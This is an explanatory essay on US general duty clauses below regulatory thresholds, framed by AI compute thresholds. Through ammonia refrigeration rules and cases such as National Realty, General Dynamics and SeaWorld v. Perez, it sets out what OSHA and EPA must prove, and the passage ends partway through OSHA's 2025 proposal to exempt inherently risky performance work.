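# General duty clauses: safety obligations below regulatory thresholds, from chemical plants to frontier AI

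## Regulatory thresholds and the duties that apply below them

A regulatory threshold is a quantity or size above which detailed legal duties apply. A general duty clause is a short, broad statutory provision that requires safe conduct from everyone who runs a given kind of risk, with no minimum size and no detailed rules. United States federal law has two well-known examples. Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act) protects workers, and section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990, protects people near sites that hold dangerous chemicals.

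Legislators now use thresholds for advanced AI as well. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a common threshold is 10^26 operations. Developers below the threshold are exempt from the main duties. Chemical plant operators have been subject to both threshold-based rules and a general duty for more than thirty years, so their experience offers evidence on whether a general duty could sensibly apply to these developers.

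### Two refrigeration plants

Two federal agencies set a threshold of 10,000 pounds for anhydrous (water-free) ammonia, a common industrial refrigerant that is corrosive to the skin, eyes and lungs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets it in its Risk Management Program (RMP), and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in its process safety management standard. A cold-storage warehouse that holds 10,500 pounds is above the threshold, while one that holds 9,500 pounds is below it.

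The larger plant falls under both. According to an EPA alert to the refrigeration industry (2015), its owner must analyze the worst-case release, compile a five-year accident history, coordinate with local emergency agencies, and file a written risk management plan and update it at least every five years. The plant will probably fall in Program 3, the strictest of the RMP's three tiers. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the program, only a process with no recent off-site accident and no schools, hospitals or other public places within reach of a worst-case release qualifies for the lightest tier, and any other process covered by OSHA's standard goes into Program 3. Program 3 requires the owner to conduct a hazard analysis every five years and a compliance audit every three, write operating procedures, train staff, maintain equipment,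 investigate accidents, and control contractors and changes to the process. EPA calls the Program 3 prevention rules "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's standard, so the owner can do most of this work once to meet both agencies' requirements, though both can enforce them.

The smaller plant owes none of it. (A plant with exactly 10,000 pounds would be an oddity. OSHA (2016) applies its standard "at or above" the threshold quantity, whereas EPA's program starts at more than that quantity, so only OSHA's rule would apply.)

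The smaller plant is still regulated. Its owner must report the ammonia to emergency planners and responders every year, as EPA's *Compliance Assurance and Enforcement Focus* (2019) reminded plants in New England. OSHA's emergency response rules also generally apply to employers with ammonia refrigeration systems, whatever the quantity of ammonia, according to an OSHA guide to those systems. But these duties mostly concern what happens after ammonia escapes, and they do little to make the owner keep the pipes from corroding.

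The law relies on the general duty for that, and the duty applies to both plants. EPA applies the Clean Air Act clause to an entire facility, regardless of the amount of chemical on site, but the clause matters more at the smaller plant. EPA's *Guidance for Implementation of the General Duty Clause* (2000) tells inspectors to apply the specific RMP requirements first and to use the general duty where none of them fits. The OSH Act clause also matters less where OSHA has written a rule for the hazard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* (2015), an employer that complies with the rule can usually cite its compliance as a defense, unless it knows that the rule is inadequate. No process safety rule applies at 9,500 pounds, so prevention there depends almost entirely on the general duty.

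### Why regulators draw a line

The most obvious advantage of a threshold is certainty. An owner or inspector can work out how much ammonia a system holds without judging whether the system is safe. A general duty does not offer this certainty. EPA's *The General Duty Clause* (2020), a fact sheet for operators, states that compliance "cannot be checked against a regulation or submission of data".

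Cost is another reason. EPA's 2026 proposal would undo much of an expansion of the RMP rules from 2024, and the agency estimates that this would save industry between $235 million and $242 million a year. For the 2,257 small private firms that it expects the change to affect, the average saving is $87,400 over ten years. These are the figures of an agency that is arguing for repeal, and they price only some of the 2024 additions, not the program as a whole. Even so, they give an idea of why Congress did not impose the full program on every site with a few hundred pounds of something toxic. (The 2024 rules remained in force in August 2026, when the law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final decision late in the year.)

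Congress also meant thresholds to direct attention to the largest risks. The U.S. Code required EPA to start with at least 100 substances that pose the greatest risk in an accidental release. For each one, EPA had to set a threshold quantity that took into account properties such as toxicity and volatility, and the amount that could foreseeably kill or injure people. EPA (1994) gave 77 toxic substances thresholds ranging from 500 to 20,000 pounds. It gave all 63 flammable substances the same threshold, 10,000 pounds, which suggests that the thresholds had to be coarse.

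In November 1993 Jim Dykes, the director of safety education at the American Institute of Baking, wrote to OSHA that its 10,000-pound threshold for ammonia looked like a "purely arbitrary amount". OSHA (1994) replied that ammonia has an extensive history of catastrophic releases and a toxicity rating of 3 on a scale of 4, and that the agency had raised the threshold from the 5,000 pounds in its draft "to better reflect its hazard". This reply is a good explanation of why ammonia is on the list, but a weak one of why the threshold is 10,000 pounds. Had OSHA kept the draft figure, the 9,500-pound plant would have to do everything OSHA requires of its larger neighbor. Any numerical threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that alone is no reason to do without one, but it does mean that a plant isn't safe just because it falls slightly below the threshold.

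### What a threshold misses

The harm from a leak depends partly on who is nearby, which a threshold based on weight doesn't reflect. In 2009, a food plant in San Francisco, Columbus Manufacturing, had two ammonia releases of a little over 200 pounds each, about a fiftieth of the threshold quantity. According to EPA, the second forced the evacuation of the plant and several neighboring businesses and closed off-ramps from Highway 101. Nearly 30 people at a facility downwind sought medical attention, and 17 people went to the hospital, one of them for four days. The harm depends on how much ammonia leaks rather than how much is stored, and a plant with 9,500 pounds, just under the threshold, can leak 200 pounds as easily as a plant with 20,000.

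RBF, a frozen dessert maker in West Hartford, Connecticut, ran its ammonia system in a building it shared with a restaurant and a theater. After a release in 2010 and a fire in 2013, EPA inspectors found conditions so dangerous that in August 2014 the agency ordered the company to remove the ammonia. When RBF could not do so quickly, EPA had it removed. The RMP's tiers take neighbors into account, but they apply only to plants already over the threshold.

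Lists of chemicals also leave gaps. OSHA's process safety standard names 137 chemicals, and the RMP rules apply only to substances on EPA's list. A site can hold any quantity of a dangerous substance that neither agency has listed without triggering the RMP rules. The danger can also depend on how a facility is equipped. EPA's fact sheet describes a facility that installed a water-based fire suppression system in rooms where it stored chemicals that react with water. If those chemicals were unlisted, or listed but present only in small amounts, the owner would have broken no RMP rule, but EPA treats the case as a breach of the general duty.

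Some firms deliberately stay just under the threshold. EPA's fact sheet includes a question from a hypothetical operator who has cut the stock of a chemical, no longer needs to file a risk management plan, and believes that the risk has fallen too. EPA answers that the general duty still applies, to "any amount". Less ammonia on site does mean a smaller worst case, and a threshold that encourages firms to hold less has done some good. But an owner who goes from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 sheds about a tenth of the ammonia and nearly all of the detailed duties, so the duties fall far more than the risk does.

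### The text and origin of the two clauses

Congress passed the OSH Act when about 14,500 American workers died of work-related injuries each year. The Congressional Research Service notes that such injuries killed more Americans between 1966 and 1970 than the Vietnam War did. The Act gave the Secretary of Labor, who acts through OSHA, the power to write safety rules. Writing one for every kind of job was impractical, so Congress added a catchall, the general duty clause. Under the U.S. Code's *Duties of employers and employees* (2022), each employer must provide a job and a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or are "likely to cause ...". The duty covers only hazards that the employer or its industry recognizes, and OSHA must prove this recognition as one of four elements of a violation. A separate paragraph requires employers to obey OSHA's detailed rules.

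In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people by EPA's count, and a similar release in Institute, West Virginia, later sent more than 100 to the hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on emergency planning and chemical reporting, and in 1990 it added section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act. The section's first paragraph places a general duty on the owners and operators of sites that handle listed chemicals or any other "extremely hazardous substance", which the Act does not define. They must identify the hazards of an accidental release with "appropriate hazard assessment techniques", "design and maintain a safe facility", take the steps necessary to prevent releases, and minimize the consequences of any release that does occur. This duty applies "in the same manner and to the same extent" as the older general duty clause in the OSH Act.

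The general duty has been in force since November 15, 1990. EPA published its list of substances in 1994 and the RMP rules in 1996, and operators then had three years to comply. So for most of the 1990s, the general duty was the only obligation to prevent accidents that section 112(r) placed on any operator, large or small. It has also been more stable than the RMP rules, which EPA expanded in 2017, cut back in 2019 and expanded again in 2024. In 2026 EPA proposed to cut them back again, but stated that this would not affect the scope of the general duty.

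| | OSH Act, section 5(a)(1) | Clean Air Act, section 112(r)(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | The employer's own employees | The public and the environment around the site |
| Who is bound | Employers in any industry, with exceptions such as most government bodies | Owners and operators of fixed sites with listed or other extremely hazardous substances, in any amount |
| Who enforces | OSHA, or a state with an OSHA-approved plan | EPA |
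| Who decides disputes | The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, then a federal court of appeals | An EPA administrative law judge for penalty orders; a federal district court if EPA sues |

Private citizens cannot enforce the Clean Air Act's general duty clause. Congress barred the citizen suits that other parts of the Act allow, and it specified that the section gives injured people no basis for claiming compensation. A neighbor with damaged lungs has to rely on other law, and if EPA lacks the staff or the will to act, people living near the plant cannot use the clause themselves.

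### How the agencies apply them

A specific standard is a detailed OSHA rule for a particular hazard, such as the process safety rule. When OSHA finds a breach of a specific standard or of the general duty, it issues a citation, a written charge that describes the violation and sets a deadline for the employer to correct it, usually with a proposed penalty. The employer can contest the citation before the Review Commission, which is independent of OSHA. EPA can order a company to comply or to pay a penalty, sue it, and, for knowing violations, ask the Attorney General to prosecute.

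Neither clause specifies what makes a refrigeration plant safe. Much of that detail comes from consensus standards, the safety codes that industry and professional bodies write. For ammonia, the main ones are Standard 2 of the International Institute of Ammonia Refrigeration and Standard 15 of the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers. The refrigeration institute has also published guidance for owners of smaller systems below the RMP threshold, such as the 9,500-pound plant. EPA holds that operators must at least meet recognized industry standards. An industry could then write itself an easy standard, but EPA reserves the power in its guidance to demand more where the existing standard would not prevent accidents.

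Many cases end in a consent settlement, in which the company accepts a penalty or a program of repairs and the agency drops the dispute. In May 2014, EPA settled with Cold Storage Solutions and three sister companies, which ran warehouses near stores and schools in Lakeville, Massachusetts. EPA alleged that they had breached the general duty by, among other things, failing to identify hazards and plan for emergencies. A small ammonia leak forced an evacuation while EPA's inspectors were on site. The companies fixed the deficiencies, paid a $108,000 penalty and agreed to spend $346,800 on safety measures for the surrounding area. Such a settlement gets the repairs done without a trial, but no judge rules on what the general duty required. The owner of a similar warehouse can therefore find out what EPA asked for, but not whether a court would have upheld it.

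## National Realty: what OSHA must prove

An employer that refuses to settle can force judges to rule on what the general duty requires. The leading ruling on the OSH Act clause is *National Realty and Construction Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1973), which arose from a $300 fine. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case without an earlier decision on the point to follow. It ruled against OSHA, and the agency's general duty cases have had to satisfy that ruling ever since.

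### The accident in Arlington

National Realty was a construction company with about 1,150 employees. On September 16, 1971, at a motel it was building in Arlington, Virginia, a foreman named O. C. Smith rode on the running board of a front-end loader as it towed an air compressor down an earth ramp. The engine stalled, the steering became heavy and the loader began to roll faster. Smith jumped off, and the loader toppled off the ramp onto him and killed him.

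Eight days later OSHA cited the company for having "permitted" an employee to ride on the loader, and proposed a penalty of $800. The company replied that it prohibited riding. The rule was unwritten, but several employees testified to it. The site superintendent recalled only four or five breaches in two years, which he or others had stopped. Smith, who was supposed to help enforce the rule, was the driver's foreman, so the driver had not told him to get off.

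A hearing examiner dismissed the citation. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission restored it by two votes to one in *National Realty & Construction Company, Inc* (1972) and cut the penalty to $300. The two commissioners in the majority mentioned steps the company might have taken, such as posting signs, threatening riders with dismissal or giving foremen another way to get around the site. According to the lead opinion, OSHA had also investigated the wrong question, because Smith would have died the same way if he had walked to the spot where the loader overturned. OSHA had presented nothing about the brakes, the steering or the slope of the ramp.

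The D.C. Circuit threw out the citation. The judges thought it "quite unlikely" that nobody could have prevented the riding, and they accepted that National Realty may well have breached its duty. But OSHA had not shown what the company should have done differently. Its inspector testified that the remedy was to tell drivers not to carry riders, and OSHA had no evidence that the company had failed to tell them. The commissioners' suggestions came too late, because the company had no chance to cross-examine anyone about them or to offer evidence in reply. The court held that OSHA must specify the steps an employer should have taken and demonstrate their "feasibility and likely utility".

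Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote the opinion, worried about selective enforcement. The duty is so broad that "violations exist almost everywhere", which gives OSHA great freedom to choose whom to charge. Making OSHA defend a particular remedy is a check on that freedom. But the check applies only after OSHA has issued a citation, and Wright conceded in a footnote that it would not make the duty any clearer to employers beforehand.

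### Preventable hazards

The OSH Act requires a workplace to be "free" of recognized hazards, not just reasonably free of them. Read literally, this would make an employer liable whenever a reckless worker got around even the best safety program. But a House committee had written that the duty was "not an absolute one", and the court agreed that Congress did not intend strict liability (liability without fault). It therefore held that a hazard nobody could prevent does not count as "recognized".

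Under this test, hazardous conduct is unpreventable if it is so bizarre that conscientious safety experts who know the industry would not plan for it. It is also unpreventable if stopping it would require methods of hiring, training, monitoring or discipline so untested or expensive that experts would broadly agree they were infeasible. Employers must keep all other hazardous conduct out of the workplace. This duty is stricter than reasonable care, and the court justified it by employers' great control over working conditions.

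Expense alone does not make a precaution infeasible. But if a precaution would clearly threaten an employer's economic survival, the court said OSHA should propose it as a regulation, open to industry comment, rather than impose it through "adventurous enforcement" of the general duty clause. This could matter a good deal to a small firm, since a measure that a large competitor can easily afford might put it out of business. The court made the point in a footnote and did not explain how to tell when a firm's survival is at stake.

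### The four elements

Courts now usually divide OSHA's burden into four elements: a hazard, recognition of it, likely death or serious harm, and a feasible way to remove or materially reduce the danger. The D.C. Circuit applied all four in *TCP Specialists, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2026). TCP, a contractor, had a crew of three at a Texas gas well to lower tools into it on a cable. In December 2022, a supervisor from another contractor, trying to relieve pressure in the well, opened one valve without making sure that another was shut. The surge burst a corroded pipe, which whipped around and killed two workers from other firms. One TCP employee went to the hospital. OSHA cited TCP because its workers had been standing needlessly close.

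OSHA has to define the hazard by the physical things that could injure employees, not as the absence of the precaution it wants. Otherwise, omitting any precaution an inspector could think of would count as a hazard. The hazard must also involve conditions or practices that the employer can control. TCP argued that it didn't control the valves or the pipe, but the court answered that the danger depended on where the workers stood, which TCP did control. Under this reasoning, OSHA can hold a small contractor responsible on a site that other firms run, but only for its own part in the danger.

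Recognition was easy to prove at the gas well because TCP's supervisor testified that he knew a pipe could explode and whip around during this operation, and the law attributed his knowledge to the company. If an employer says it didn't know about a hazard, OSHA can rely on what safety experts familiar with the industry commonly know. In National Realty, the company's own rule against riding and a similar Army Corps of Engineers rule were enough to prove recognition.

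Moran, the Review Commission's chairman, had objected to the use of the Corps rule. He pointed out that the Corps also barred people under 21 from driving vehicles that carried personnel, so by the majority's reasoning an employer would seem to break the law if a 20-year-old drove colleagues in a station wagon. He had a point, because organizations prohibit many things that are not deadly. But the D.C. Circuit treated the two rules only as evidence, which an employer could try to rebut, and OSHA must still prove separately that the hazard is likely to cause death or serious harm. Using rules as evidence also means, more awkwardly, that an employer's own precautions can help prove the case against it.

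#### Hazards that only instruments detect

In *American Smelting and Refining Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1974), the Eighth Circuit extended the category of recognized hazards to dangers that nobody can see or smell. In June 1971, federal inspectors attached air-sampling pumps to seven workers at a lead refinery in Omaha, Nebraska, for about three hours. Five of the samples exceeded 0.2 milligrams of lead per cubic meter of air, a limit the industry had accepted for years, and the highest was 14 times that limit. OSHA proposed a $600 penalty.

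The company argued that a hazard is "recognized" only if people can detect it with their own senses. Representative William Steiger had given this reading some support just before the House's final vote on the Act, when he told members that the duty did not cover hazards which "require technical or testing devices." The court found that Congress had already rejected this idea. Steiger had earlier proposed a duty that covered only "readily apparent" hazards, and both chambers chose "recognized" instead. The judges added that a clause limited to hazards workers could sense would not cover carbon monoxide or asbestos.

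The ruling is much less help to OSHA, however, where a hazard is new and experts disagree about how to measure it. An instrument reading proves recognition only if people in the field already agree on what reading is dangerous. In this case, lead poisoning was an "ancient ill", and the company's own expert agreed that 0.2 milligrams was the accepted national standard. The court stressed that it was not dealing with a new danger or a serious dispute over the safe level.

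#### Likely harm, without an injury

The D.C. Circuit treated a practice as "likely" to cause serious harm if it could do so without a "freakish or utterly implausible" combination of events. The court rejected a mathematical test and did not require the harm to be more likely than not. It presumed that any one ride on a loader had less than an even chance of ending in a serious accident. Because the required probability is low, this element depends mostly on how bad the harm would be.

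OSHA can act before anyone is hurt. The Eighth Circuit held in a case against Vy Lactos Laboratories that a violation requires no actual death or injury, and it later applied that rule to the lead refinery. About a tenth of the employees tested there had unsafe levels of lead in their blood or urine, but nobody had shown that any worker was ill. An accident, even a fatal one, does not by itself prove a violation. It is good evidence, though, and the two deaths at the gas well left little dispute about this element.

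#### Feasible abatement

This element comes from OSHA's defeat in National Realty. In its case against TCP, OSHA called Paul Luker, a safety consultant with about 35 years of experience in oil and gas. He testified that the company should have kept workers who had no essential task at least 100 feet from the wellhead, that firms routinely did so in comparable operations, and that neither of the TCP workers inside that distance needed to be there. TCP's own expert agreed that the distance would have reduced the risk, and nobody farther away had been hurt. OSHA had also proposed tying down the pipe. The hearing judge rejected that measure because TCP had no authority over the pipe, but OSHA needed only one workable measure to prove this element.

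If the employer already has safety procedures, OSHA must show that they are inadequate, as the D.C. Circuit (2014) held in a case about SeaWorld's killer whale trainers. TCP had no procedures for this hazard, but the lead refinery had a program. It had spent more than $400,000 on engineering controls since 1960, handed out respirators, and tested workers' blood and urine. But when the inspectors arrived, all but one of the workers they saw had their respirators hanging around their necks, and the record did not show that the company had moved any worker because of a bad test result. Monitoring counts as a precaution only if someone acts on the results, and the Eighth Circuit observed that the refinery's testing "merely disclosed" the hazard.

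OSHA can demand more than an industry usually does. The D.C. Circuit held that a precaution need not be customary as long as experts consider it feasible. In Chevron Oil (1983), the Review Commission refused to accept a company's adherence to industry practice as an excuse. But employers also have a right to fair notice. When they complain that the clause is too vague, the D.C. Circuit asks whether a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known that the law required the proposed measure. These two positions are in some tension, since the further OSHA goes beyond common practice, the harder it is to argue that a prudent employer would have known. Consensus standards help OSHA because they show both that a measure is feasible and that the industry has heard of it.

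OSHA now lists possible remedies in its citations. Open Casebook's *OSHA Enforcement* reproduces several citations that the agency issued in 2016 to Pilgrim's Pride, a chicken processor in Florida. In one, OSHA accuses the company of delaying medical care for injured workers and lists twelve methods of correction, from hiring an occupational physician as a consultant to providing professional translators. In another, for a conveyor that could amputate a worker's fingers or hand, it lists a guard plate or a grating cover. An employer that receives such a citation knows much more about what OSHA wants than National Realty did, but it learns this only after the inspection.

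### When a specific standard applies

OSHA normally cannot use the general duty clause where one of its specific standards covers the hazard. The Review Commission called this its consistent position in Kastalon (1986), a case about the chemical MOCA. OSHA had issued a standard for MOCA in 1974, but a court struck it down because the agency had not followed the required procedure. With no standard in force, the rule against using the clause did not apply. OSHA can thus fall back on the clause where rulemaking fails or stalls, as it has for heat.

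OSHA's use of the general duty clause to get ahead of its own rulemaking is more contentious. The agency had published a lead standard a month before it inspected the Omaha refinery, but the standard was not yet in force. Moran accused OSHA of having "jumped the gun". He argued that specific standards go through public comment and let employers apply for exemptions, and that a general duty citation bypasses both. The Eighth Circuit called his analysis generally sound but upheld the citation because the industry had accepted the same limit for years.

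Because standards come first, the clause accounts for a small part of OSHA's work. Abrams (2016) reports about 1,350 general duty violations in fiscal year 2008 and 1,600 in 2010. These figures are old, but they show the rough scale.

The main exception comes from the D.C. Circuit's *International Union v. General Dynamics Land Systems Division* (1987). General Dynamics built M-1 Abrams tanks in Detroit, where workers cleaned up oil leaks with a freon solvent, sometimes by pouring gallons of it into a tank's hull. OSHA's standard limited average exposure over an eight-hour shift to 1,000 parts per million. But the vapor is heavier than air and can quickly displace the oxygen in an enclosed space, even if average exposure stays under the limit. In September 1983 a worker named Charles Paling poured solvent into a tank, ventilated it for about 45 minutes and climbed back in. He lost consciousness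 and spent six days in the hospital.

An administrative law judge found no proof that the company had exceeded the freon limit, and held that the standard displaced the general duty. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that compliance with a standard is no defense for an employer that knows the standard will not protect its workers. The court reasoned that Congress created the general duty by statute, so OSHA cannot release employers from it by writing a regulation.

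When the case came back, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission upheld the citation for fully assembled tanks in *Secretary of Labor v. General Dynamics Land System Division, Inc*. The company had plenty of warning. Other workers had become dizzy or passed out, the union had filed three grievances, and the company's own bulletins told workers to use no more than a pint of solvent without ventilation, a limit that workers and supervisors almost totally ignored. The company already had an entry procedure for other confined spaces in the plant, which made it hard to argue that one was infeasible for the tanks.

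This exception depends on what the employer actually knows. An employer that has investigated its hazards closely may therefore have to do more than one that has only followed the standard, which gives a cynical employer a reason not to investigate. The incentive is weaker where no standard exists, because OSHA can then rely on what the industry knows about a hazard, even if the employer was unaware of it.

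### Limits on the clause's force

Because the OSH Act clause protects only an employer's own employees, OSHA must prove that at least one of them was exposed to the hazard, according to Abrams. The two people who died at the gas well worked for other firms, so OSHA's case against TCP had to rest on the danger to TCP's crew. OSHA must also issue the citation within six months.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, limited the fines in *Reich v. Arcadian Corporation* (1997). In July 1992 a reactor exploded at Arcadian's fertilizer plant in Lake Charles, Louisiana. The blast threw the reactor's 19,000-pound steel head 500 feet and scattered debris over 600 acres. OSHA alleged that the company had already detected leaks in the reactor's lining and failed to act. The agency counted a separate willful violation for each of the 87 employees in danger,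 at $50,000 each, totaling $4.35 million.

The court allowed only one violation. OSHA had argued that the Act requires a safe workplace for "each of" an employer's employees, so each endangered worker was a separate breach. The judges read the phrase to mean that the duty covers every employee, and held that the employer must prevent the hazardous condition. Since there was only one such condition, the maximum penalty fell to $70,000. OSHA objected that this sum would not deter a large company that knowingly endangered many workers, and the court told it to take the argument to Congress. The Review Commission can consider the number of workers when it sets a penalty, but it cannot exceed the maximum.

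The maximum penalties have since risen, reaching $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one in January 2025. Actual penalties are often much lower. TCP's was $6,250, after an accident that killed two people. Open Casebook reports that penalties for serious violations of all kinds averaged $959 in 2001, when the maximum was $7,000, and that 90% of cases end in a settlement with a reduced fine. The Act's criminal penalties for a worker's death apply to willful breaches of OSHA's standards and regulations, not to breaches of the general duty alone.

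For many employers, complying with the order to fix the hazard probably costs more than the fine. But an employer that contests a citation does not have to fix the hazard while the case is pending. Workers remain in danger until the employer acts, so OSHA has a reason to settle quickly and accept a smaller penalty. In National Realty, more than two years passed between the citation and the court's decision.

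## SeaWorld: hazards that are part of the business

When a business sells an activity that is itself dangerous, a precaution may change what customers pay to see, whereas a builder can keep foremen off its loaders and still put up the same motel. OSHA faced this problem in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), which it won two to one in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, dissented, and in 2025 OSHA proposed to adopt his view.

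### The death of Dawn Brancheau

On February 24, 2010, Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld in Orlando, Florida, was performing with a killer whale named Tilikum in front of an audience. She lay on her back on a platform a few inches under water, and Tilikum was supposed to copy her by rolling over. Instead he grabbed her, pulled her into the pool and would not let go, and she drowned.

SeaWorld classified its trainers' work with whales by the depth of the water. "Drywork" meant staying out of the pool or on ledges no more than knee-deep, and anything deeper was "waterwork". OSHA alleged that SeaWorld had willfully breached the general duty by letting unprotected trainers do drywork with Tilikum, and by letting trainers do both kinds of work with its other killer whales without adequate protection. OSHA suggested a physical barrier for work with Tilikum. For the other whales, it suggested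 barriers, decking systems, oxygen supplies, or other controls that protected trainers at least as well. It proposed a $70,000 penalty.

An administrative law judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission heard the case over nine days in September and November 2011. The judge upheld the citation but downgraded it from willful to serious, because OSHA had no specific standard for work with killer whales and had not shown that SeaWorld knew it was breaking the law or was indifferent to its trainers' safety. The judge cut the penalty to $7,000 and limited the order to performances, leaving out the cleaning and care of the animals. The Commission declined to review the decision, so SeaWorld took it to the D.C. Circuit. The fine can't have mattered much to SeaWorld, which the investment firm Blackstone then owned, but the order threatened the close contact between trainers and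 whales that was a large part of the show.

### What SeaWorld's own records proved

SeaWorld contested recognition and feasible abatement, two of the four elements that OSHA must prove. Brancheau's death had settled the other two. SeaWorld also faced a deferential standard of review, under which the court accepts the Commission's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

Much of the evidence that SeaWorld recognized the hazard came from its own precautions. Tilikum had killed a trainer at a marine park in Vancouver in 1991. SeaWorld therefore banned waterwork with him, allowed only a team of experienced trainers to do drywork, and made guests and other staff stand five feet behind the pool wall or three feet from his head. The court took these rules as proof that SeaWorld knew he could hurt people outside the water.

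There was also plenty of evidence of danger from the other whales. A substantial portion of SeaWorld's killer whales had at least one incident report. Whales had bitten trainers, lunged at them from the water and pulled them in. In 2006 one dragged a trainer under by the foot and submerged him repeatedly for about ten minutes. In 2009 a whale that SeaWorld owned and had trained killed a trainer at a park in Spain. SeaWorld's managers had also repeatedly urged caution around killer whales in general.

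SeaWorld replied that its safety program controlled the risk. It rewarded whales with food for the behavior it wanted and taught trainers to spot "precursors", signs that a whale may be about to turn aggressive. But its incident reports showed that whales had sometimes attacked without a visible precursor or ignored the emergency signals meant to stop them. The administrative law judge thought SeaWorld was holding its trainers to a "near-impossible standard" by relying on them to foresee unpredictable behavior.

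SeaWorld objected that OSHA had to prove the safety program inadequate, and that the judge had instead used the program as evidence against the company. It cited a case in which OSHA had wanted the Postal Service to give letter carriers more visible clothing. OSHA lost that case because it couldn't show that poor visibility had caused drivers to hit carriers who were wearing their existing reflective gear, or that the new clothing would have made a difference. SeaWorld's objection failed because its own files recorded many incidents that its precautions had not prevented. Without such records, OSHA would have had more difficulty proving its case, at least before someone died.

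OSHA's expert added less to the case than SeaWorld's incident reports, which would have been damaging without him. He had spent thousands of hours observing killer whales in the wild but had never studied or trained captive ones. He testified that Tilikum's attack resembled about 100 foraging encounters he had seen at sea. SeaWorld's expert had worked as one of its trainers. The D.C. Circuit let the judge credit OSHA's expert, who had also read nearly 100 of the incident reports.

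Feasibility was the easier element, since SeaWorld had already done most of what OSHA wanted. After Brancheau's death, it stopped waterwork with all of its killer whales and kept trainers behind a barrier or at a minimum distance from Tilikum. It never argued that extending these protections to the other whales was unaffordable or technologically impossible. OSHA therefore only had to show that SeaWorld could extend its existing measures to the other whales and keep them in place, and did not have to specify exactly how. An employer that tightens its safety rules after an accident may thus give OSHA proof of feasibility. This probably does little to discourage employers from tightening their rules, because an employer that changes nothing after a death runs a greater risk of another one.

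SeaWorld also argued that it had no fair notice. California's safety agency had inspected its San Diego park in 2006, after a whale broke a bone in a trainer's foot, and had issued no citation over the whales. But the agency's report warned that there was "no guarantee" of keeping employees safe once they got into the water with a killer whale. The court thought SeaWorld could have anticipated that it would have to make its temporary measures after earlier incidents permanent.

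### Whether an inherent risk can be a recognized hazard

SeaWorld's most far-reaching argument was that a risk inherent in a business can never be a "recognized hazard". Its lawyer, Eugene Scalia, wrote in a brief quoted by Insurance Journal (2014) that OSHA could not use the clause to "force a company to change the very product it offers the public". He compared the citation to a ban on blocking and tackling in professional football, or to a speed limit for stock car races.

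The argument drew on *Pelron* (1986), a Review Commission decision about a chemical manufacturer that worked with ethylene oxide. OSHA had cited the company after an explosion, and the administrative law judge had defined the hazard as the possibility of unreacted ethylene oxide accumulating. The Commission threw out the citation. It reasoned that some industrial activities are dangerous by nature, and that if OSHA could call an industry's normal activities a recognized hazard, the agency would almost have proved its case by definition.

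Kavanaugh thought *Pelron* decided the case. On his reading, OSHA may reduce the risks of making a product but may not forbid the product. That distinction is easy to apply to construction, where the product is a building and OSHA can change how workers put it up. In a sport or a live show, he argued, "the product is the production", and any change to how the performers work also changes what the audience has bought. Even the administrative law judge who upheld the citation had agreed that SeaWorld's business model was based on the spectacle of close contact.

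Kavanaugh also accused the Labor Department, OSHA's parent, of treating like cases differently. Its lawyers had said it had no power to ban tackling in the National Football League (NFL) or high speeds in NASCAR's stock car races, because these are "intrinsic" to the sports. The department argued that SeaWorld could drop close contact and stay in business. Kavanaugh replied that the NFL could also ban tackling and NASCAR could impose a speed limit. He wrote that the department could not explain why contact with whales was less intrinsic to SeaWorld's shows than tackling is to football.

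Kavanaugh's main concern was who should decide whether a show is too dangerous. He argued that Congress knew about football, boxing and the circus when it passed the OSH Act in 1970, and did not suggest that a vaguely worded clause would let the Labor Department redesign them. In his view, legislatures, state regulators and courts hearing injury claims could all restrict a dangerous show, and the industries also regulate themselves. He took no position on whether SeaWorld's shows were too dangerous. He also did not claim that stadiums and theme parks were exempt from the Act, since OSHA could still protect the people who cook the hot dogs or build the stage.

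Judge Judith Rogers, writing for herself and Chief Judge Merrick Garland, read *Pelron* more narrowly. In that case, nobody could eliminate the mere possibility that ethylene oxide would accumulate, so the only remedy would have been to close the plant. At SeaWorld, barriers and distance would prevent the danger, and the shows would continue, as they had without waterwork for more than three years. Tilikum could perform almost all of the same behaviors with a barrier between him and the trainers. SeaWorld had never argued that the limits hurt its profits, and at oral argument its lawyer disavowed the idea that the public's sense of danger was essential to the business.

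Rogers also thought that Kavanaugh's principle would extend to loggers, roofers, firefighters and people who handle explosives, who do dangerous work as a normal part of their jobs and could also be called willing participants. Congress put the duty on employers, whether or not employees accept the risk, and could have written an exemption for entertainment if it had wanted one. OSHA had already cited other shows, including one for a staged Old West gunfight. Kavanaugh replied that almost all of these cases concerned something other than the performers' normal activities, though that is hard to reconcile with the gunfight.

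The majority declined to address the football comparison. SeaWorld had not raised it before the Commission, so by statute the court could not consider it, and OSHA could address the NFL if it ever tried to regulate the NFL. Kavanaugh replied that the Labor Department had lost the right to object to the late argument by not objecting to it. Administrative Law Matters' *Tort Law Meets Administrative Law Meets a Killer Whale*, a blog commentary on the ruling, calls the dissent "entertaining" but not compelling, because the Act overrides the ordinary rule that people who accept a risk cannot complain of it. That answers the point about willing trainers but not Kavanaugh's point about the product. The majority answered the product point mostly by relying on what SeaWorld had conceded, so a company that could prove its customers came for the danger would have had a better case.

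### OSHA's proposal to adopt the dissent

On July 1, 2025, OSHA announced that it "preliminarily concurs" with Kavanaugh's concerns. OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), a proposed rule, would exempt a hazard from the general duty on three conditions:

- The hazard arises from an inherently risky activity that is integral to the essential function of a "professional or performance-based occupation".
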